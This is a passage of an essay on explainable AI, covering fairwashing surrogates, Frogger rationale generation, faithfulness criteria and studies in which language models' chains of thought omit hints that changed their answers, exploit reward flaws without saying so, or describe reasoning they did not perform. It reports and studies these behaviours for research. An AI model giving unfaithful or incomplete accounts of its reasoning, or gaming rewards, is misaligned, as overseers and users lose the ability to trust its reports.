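Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would be more accurate, though a similar warning was not enough for the law students.

Rudin's main remedy is to use a model people can read. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. She expects readable models to exist for many problems because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and some of these are likely to be simple.

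NEOMYCIN's designers had done the same when they rebuilt the solver so that its own steps would make sense. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records and credit histories. She also describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training photographs and is about as accurate as an ordinary network. None of her examples is a model that writes text.

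### Making an unfair model look fair

Unlike ProPublica, a company accused of discrimination might want to mislead people. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) tested how easily such a company could find a surrogate that imitates an unfair model but looks much fairer. They call this rationalization.

They measured two things. Fidelity again means how often the surrogate and the black box give the same answer. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable answer:

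unfairness = |P(favourable, given group 1) − P(favourable, given group 2)|

For example, a model that predicts a high income for 30 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women has an unfairness of 0.13.

Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low score on this formula:

score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases on which the rule list and the black box give different answers. The dishonest company chooses β, which sets how much looking fair matters, and λ, which sets the penalty for long lists.

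Suppose two lists have four rules each, and λ is 0.005. The first disagrees with the black box on 6 per cent of cases and has an unfairness of 0.13. The second disagrees on 9.2 per cent and has an unfairness of 0.058. With β at 0, the first scores 0.080 and the second 0.112, so the company would get the more accurate list. With β at 0.5, the scores are 0.115 and 0.095, so it would get the fairer-looking one.

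Aïvodji and colleagues trained black boxes on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and on the criminal records that ProPublica had used. They imagined a group of people suing over the results they had received, and used LaundryML to generate 50 rule lists for that group at each of 12 settings. They then picked the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the black box.

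| Data | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the chosen rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| New arrests | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income result is more worrying. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the black box but the least important in the rules. For new arrests, the rules disagreed with the black box in a quarter of cases, which a careful auditor with access to the black box would notice.

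Explaining one decision at a time proved easier, because the surrogate has to agree with the black box about only one person and look fair only among similar people. At the highest setting of β, LaundryML found a completely fair-looking model for every woman in the test whom the income model had placed in the lower group. If an explainer can always find a fair-looking account of an unfair decision, finding one is no evidence that the decision was fair. Similarly, ChatGPT wrote arguments for both right and wrong answers, so the fact that it could argue for an answer was no evidence that the answer was right.

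The 2019 experiments gave some hope of catching the deception, because the rules tended to fit new people slightly less well than the people suing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found this hope mostly unjustified in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, which tested four datasets, several types of black box and four definitions of fairness. Surrogates at least 50 per cent less unfair than the black box still agreed with it on more than 81 per cent of cases in the criminal records dataset and more than 90 per cent in the other three. They agreed with the black box about as often for people outside the original group.

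The surrogate also agreed about as often with a different black box trained for the same task. A company could therefore replace its model and keep using the old explanation. A reader can learn little about how any one model works from an explanation that fits several equally well.

### A frog that explains itself like a person

Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology set out to produce explanations that did not come from the program's own reasoning. They tested this on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river by jumping between floating logs. The agent that plays it learns to estimate the future reward of each move in each situation, and picks the move with the highest estimate. A faithful explanation of a move to the left would be little more than the fact that "left" had the highest estimate.

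In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) instead wanted the agent to give the explanation a person would have given for the same move. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, wrote a grammar that could produce similar sentences, and trained a neural network to match sentences to moves. The network chose the right kind of sentence between 69 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right at most about 20 per cent of the time.

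They then showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically in a version of the game. One gave humanlike reasons, one announced its moves, and one displayed its numbers. More participants ranked the robot that gave reasons first for satisfaction than either of the others. One participant liked being able to "get into" its mind, but the reasons had come from a network trained to imitate the recorded players.

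Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) reported a larger version in *Automated Rationale Generation*. They collected more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it, and the players could correct the transcript. This time they trained the network on the players' own words. They also replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the old term suggested making excuses.

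They built two versions of the network, one that took as input only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, which is all the agent needs to play well, and one that took the whole board. For a move to the left, the first produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". The second produced a longer account of which logs would arrive in time and what the frog would do if one drifted off the screen.

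Sixty-three people stated a preference between the two.

| Which style they preferred | Nearby area only | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| For confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| After the agent made a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| After an unexpected move | 18 | 45 |

People therefore preferred reasons that could include things the agent didn't need to see. This supports Wick and Thompson's belief that an explainer should be free to use knowledge the solver never used. But one participant wanted the fuller reasons after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". The agent had not done that reasoning, so there was nothing in it to fix. This participant was imagining a developer's job, and Kühn and Birk had concluded in 1993 that developers need a trace.

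The ratings are also weak evidence of how well the sentences explain a machine. In the study that introduced them, human players made the frog's moves and the network supplied reasons afterwards, so participants could judge only whether the reasons suited the moves.

Ehsan and colleagues said that rationalizations need not reflect the real decision process, and that people who need accuracy may need another kind of explanation as well. Like Wick before them, they defended the method by pointing out that people also give reasons without full access to their own motives. But the *Frogger* network had even less to work with than REX. REX's explainer searched written knowledge of causes and might find no path to the answer, whereas the network produced a sentence for any move, including a mistake such as moving the frog into the river.

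### Why readers can't judge faithfulness

The *Frogger* studies measured how convincing the reasons were, and their designers did not claim to measure anything else. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many other researchers confuse this plausibility with faithfulness. They warn that if a judge believes an explanation of a prediction about reoffending reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

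They conclude that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give, since a model can be right or wrong for reasons that would not occur to a person.

Better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would make better decisions, though the highlighting never showed what the model had relied on. The example also gives some support to Kühn and Birk, who thought end users mainly need to know how good an answer is, since an explanation can help users judge that even when it is false about the model.

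What should researchers measure instead? Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing:

- **Models.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Tests of a surrogate's fidelity rely on this.
- **Predictions.** A model makes similar decisions on similar cases if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes completely when a case barely changes is therefore suspect.
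- **Parts.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their effects are independent. A researcher can delete the supposedly important words and check whether the answer changes.

The bail experiment shows why we can't assume that a surrogate is faithful to a black box just because the two agree. Frequent disagreement, however, does prove that the surrogate is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want evidence that Rudin's readable models explain their own answers faithfully. Researchers once assumed that attention, a mechanism that weights the words in a text, showed which words mattered to a network, but later tests cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They ask for a graded measure of faithfulness, so that people can judge when an explanation is faithful enough for a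 particular use.

### Adding 36 and 59

A large language model can explain its own answers without a surrogate or second network. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps look very much like a trace. Writing them makes the answers to complicated problems more accurate, so at least some of the steps seem to help produce the answers.

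In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead readers about how it reached its answer. In one test, they gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning in favour of it that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration of the problem in modern language models. It also reports later cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave answers that the hints had plainly influenced.

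Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

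The schoolbook method is valid, and a child could learn from it, just as the student learned from the teacher's integration by parts, but it was a false account of what the network had done. RIETO had no "How?" button, but Claude answered a "how" question much as a textbook would.

The researchers' own account is also a simplification. They found the two routes by studying a simplified stand-in for the network, then tested them by changing activity inside the network itself. Other researchers have found equally unfamiliar methods. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark titled "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition".

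### Did the hint get a mention?

Looking inside a network is slow work, so most researchers use a test that needs only questions and answers:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to C, assume that the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

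Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

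Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a tidy argument for each answer. This happened with 13 per cent of the question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

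Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly on one test and very well on the other, but the tests measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a planted hint had changed, and measured how often the model's text failed to mention the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often contradictions appeared in responses to ordinary questions. A model may rarely rationalize on ordinary questions and still do so most of the time when something improper has influenced its answer.

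*Lie to Me* (2026) compared the long thinking text that newer models write with the separate, shorter answer that follows. These models mention hints far more often than earlier ones did, but mostly in the thinking text, where users are less likely to look.

| Model | Thinking text acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
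| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open models that had followed misleading hints, and found that in 55.4 per cent of cases the thinking text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. It identified acknowledgements by searching for words related to the hint. This method is rough, because a text can mention an expert's opinion without saying that the model followed it.

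The separation between thinking text and answer resembles the distinction Paris, Wick and Thompson drew in 1988 between the line of reasoning and the line of explanation. A user who reads only the answer gets something like REX's output at a loose setting, with the hint filtered out. But REX's designers chose what the filter would remove, whereas nobody wrote a rule that made GPT-OSS-120B leave out hints.

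A user who reads a model's thinking text along with its answer may still not see the reasoning that produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some reach an answer early, then keep writing steps as if they had not yet reached one.

The figures also depend on the method used to judge the texts. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method put overall faithfulness at 69.7 per cent and another put it at 82.6 per cent. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the gap widened to 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single percentage. In every family of models, the texts were less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where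 and How Preference Cues* (2026) likewise found that the results depend on how a hint about someone's preference reaches the model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint that the answer is C leads a model to look for a weakness in option B, and the model rejects B because it finds a real one. A text that describes the weakness is accurate but leaves out why the model looked for it. MYCIN's replies were incomplete in a similar way, because they gave the rule without the reason behind it.

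The objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as a fabrication. It is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the answer, because a true but partial account can still leave out what the answer depended on. It also does not defend Claude's explanation of the sum, which described steps that Claude had not taken.

### Training a model to report on itself

If people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, it might still be possible to check it against measurements of the network. Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing techniques for studying networks to determine what a particular internal signal represents, how changing the network's internal activity would change its output, and which words in the input affected the answer. They then trained language models to state these facts in ordinary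 language and scored their statements against the measurements.

After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds with some success. The score largely avoids the problem Jacovi and Goldberg described, because it depends on what happens in the network and not on whether a reader likes the explanation.

Li and colleagues also found that a model generally explained its own computations better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable. Nisbett and Wilson had given people much the same test of self-knowledge, and the trained language models passed it, at least on these narrow questions.

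But if the technique that produced the training answers misidentifies what a signal represents, the model learns to repeat the mistake fluently. The facts are also narrow. It is useful to know that the word "expert" affected an answer, which is the sort of thing chains of thought leave out, but that fact alone doesn't give a physician or a householder an argument they could follow. Someone would still have to turn many such facts into a readable explanation, which is what Wick and Thompson designed REX to do.

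### Who cites Wick and Thompson?

These later researchers returned to the problem Wick and Thompson had raised, but there is little evidence that they learned of it from Wick and Thompson's work. The later works that cite the pair are mostly surveys. Mueller and colleagues describe REX as a secondary system built to "reconstruct" a more understandable argument, and warn that justifications can deceive if they aim to win trust without showing a system's limits. William Clancey, who had built GUIDON and NEOMYCIN, co-wrote that review. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites Wick and Thompson's 1989 paper. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, place REX between MYCIN and surrogate models in a short history of the field, but do not suggest that REX led to surrogate models.

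The papers that revived or attacked the idea show no such connection. Neither *Frogger* paper cites Wick and Thompson. Nor do Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg, or the 2019 paper on fairwashing. Ehsan and colleagues even said that giving explanations that need not represent the program's decision process was a novel approach to the kind of problem they were studying. They may have been right about that kind of problem, since REX did not play games, but Wick and Thompson had proposed the general idea almost thirty years earlier.

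Some of the newer ideas still closely resemble those from expert systems. Rudin separates explanations of how a model works from explanations of how the world works, which is nearly the same as Wick's distinction between decision explanations and world explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, as coupling was in REX. But they trace the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 book on mathematical logic, and do not mention the expert-system researchers who had made fidelity their first requirement.

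*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021) describes the pattern closest in design to REX. A learned model labels an image, and a separate reasoning program then uses background knowledge to build a "rational reconstruction" that justifies the label but may not reflect how the model computed it. This is REX's design with a neural network in place of the expert system. The similar name is weak evidence of influence, because philosophers of science had used the phrase "rational reconstruction" for decades.

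Ideas can also spread through teaching and conversation, so the missing references don't rule out influence, but they do make independent rediscovery the more likely explanation. Expert systems had gone out of fashion, and most of the new researchers came from machine learning. They and the builders of expert systems met the same problem because a good explanation for a listener often differs from a good record of a computation.

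### What the 1993 debate could not foresee

The debate over expert systems anticipated the main objection. Kühn and Birk asked what a convincing explanation is worth if the solver may never have used the knowledge in it. The same question applies to fairwashing and to a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Kühn and Birk also asked whether the solver would use that knowledge on similar problems. Arcuschin and colleagues tested something very similar when they reversed their questions, because a model that followed its stated argument would not answer yes to both versions.

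Kühn and Birk's answer to the objection works less well for language models. They could tell developers to use the trace because the planner's steps were readable. With a language model, developers can record every multiplication and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Even finding the two routes a model used for one small sum took research. Developers now often read the model's own account of its reasoning because they have nothing better, although Kühn and Birk thought reconstruction unsuitable for this use.

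The explainers of that time were also easier to check. People had written RIETO's rules one at a time, and a user who doubted one could ask for its source. If REX's explainer had contained a false statement about damp, somebody could have found and deleted it. No one wrote the *Frogger* network's reasons for moving left or Claude's account of carrying the 1, so nobody can fix an error in them by deleting an entry.

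REX's explainer was separate from the solver, so its designers always knew which program had produced which text. Surrogate models and the *Frogger* network are also separate from the systems they explain. But in a language model, the same network may produce both the answer and the reasons, and a reader can't tell from the words whether a sentence helped to produce the answer or only justifies it.

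The largest difference is that a language model can become more persuasive when people believe its explanations. REX was already biased, since it searched for support for whatever the expert system had concluded, but it didn't become more persuasive each time a householder believed it. If a language model's training rewards answers that people or other models find convincing, it will learn to write convincing reasons, whether or not they are true of the model or of the world, as the "sneaky" prover in the OpenAI experiment did.
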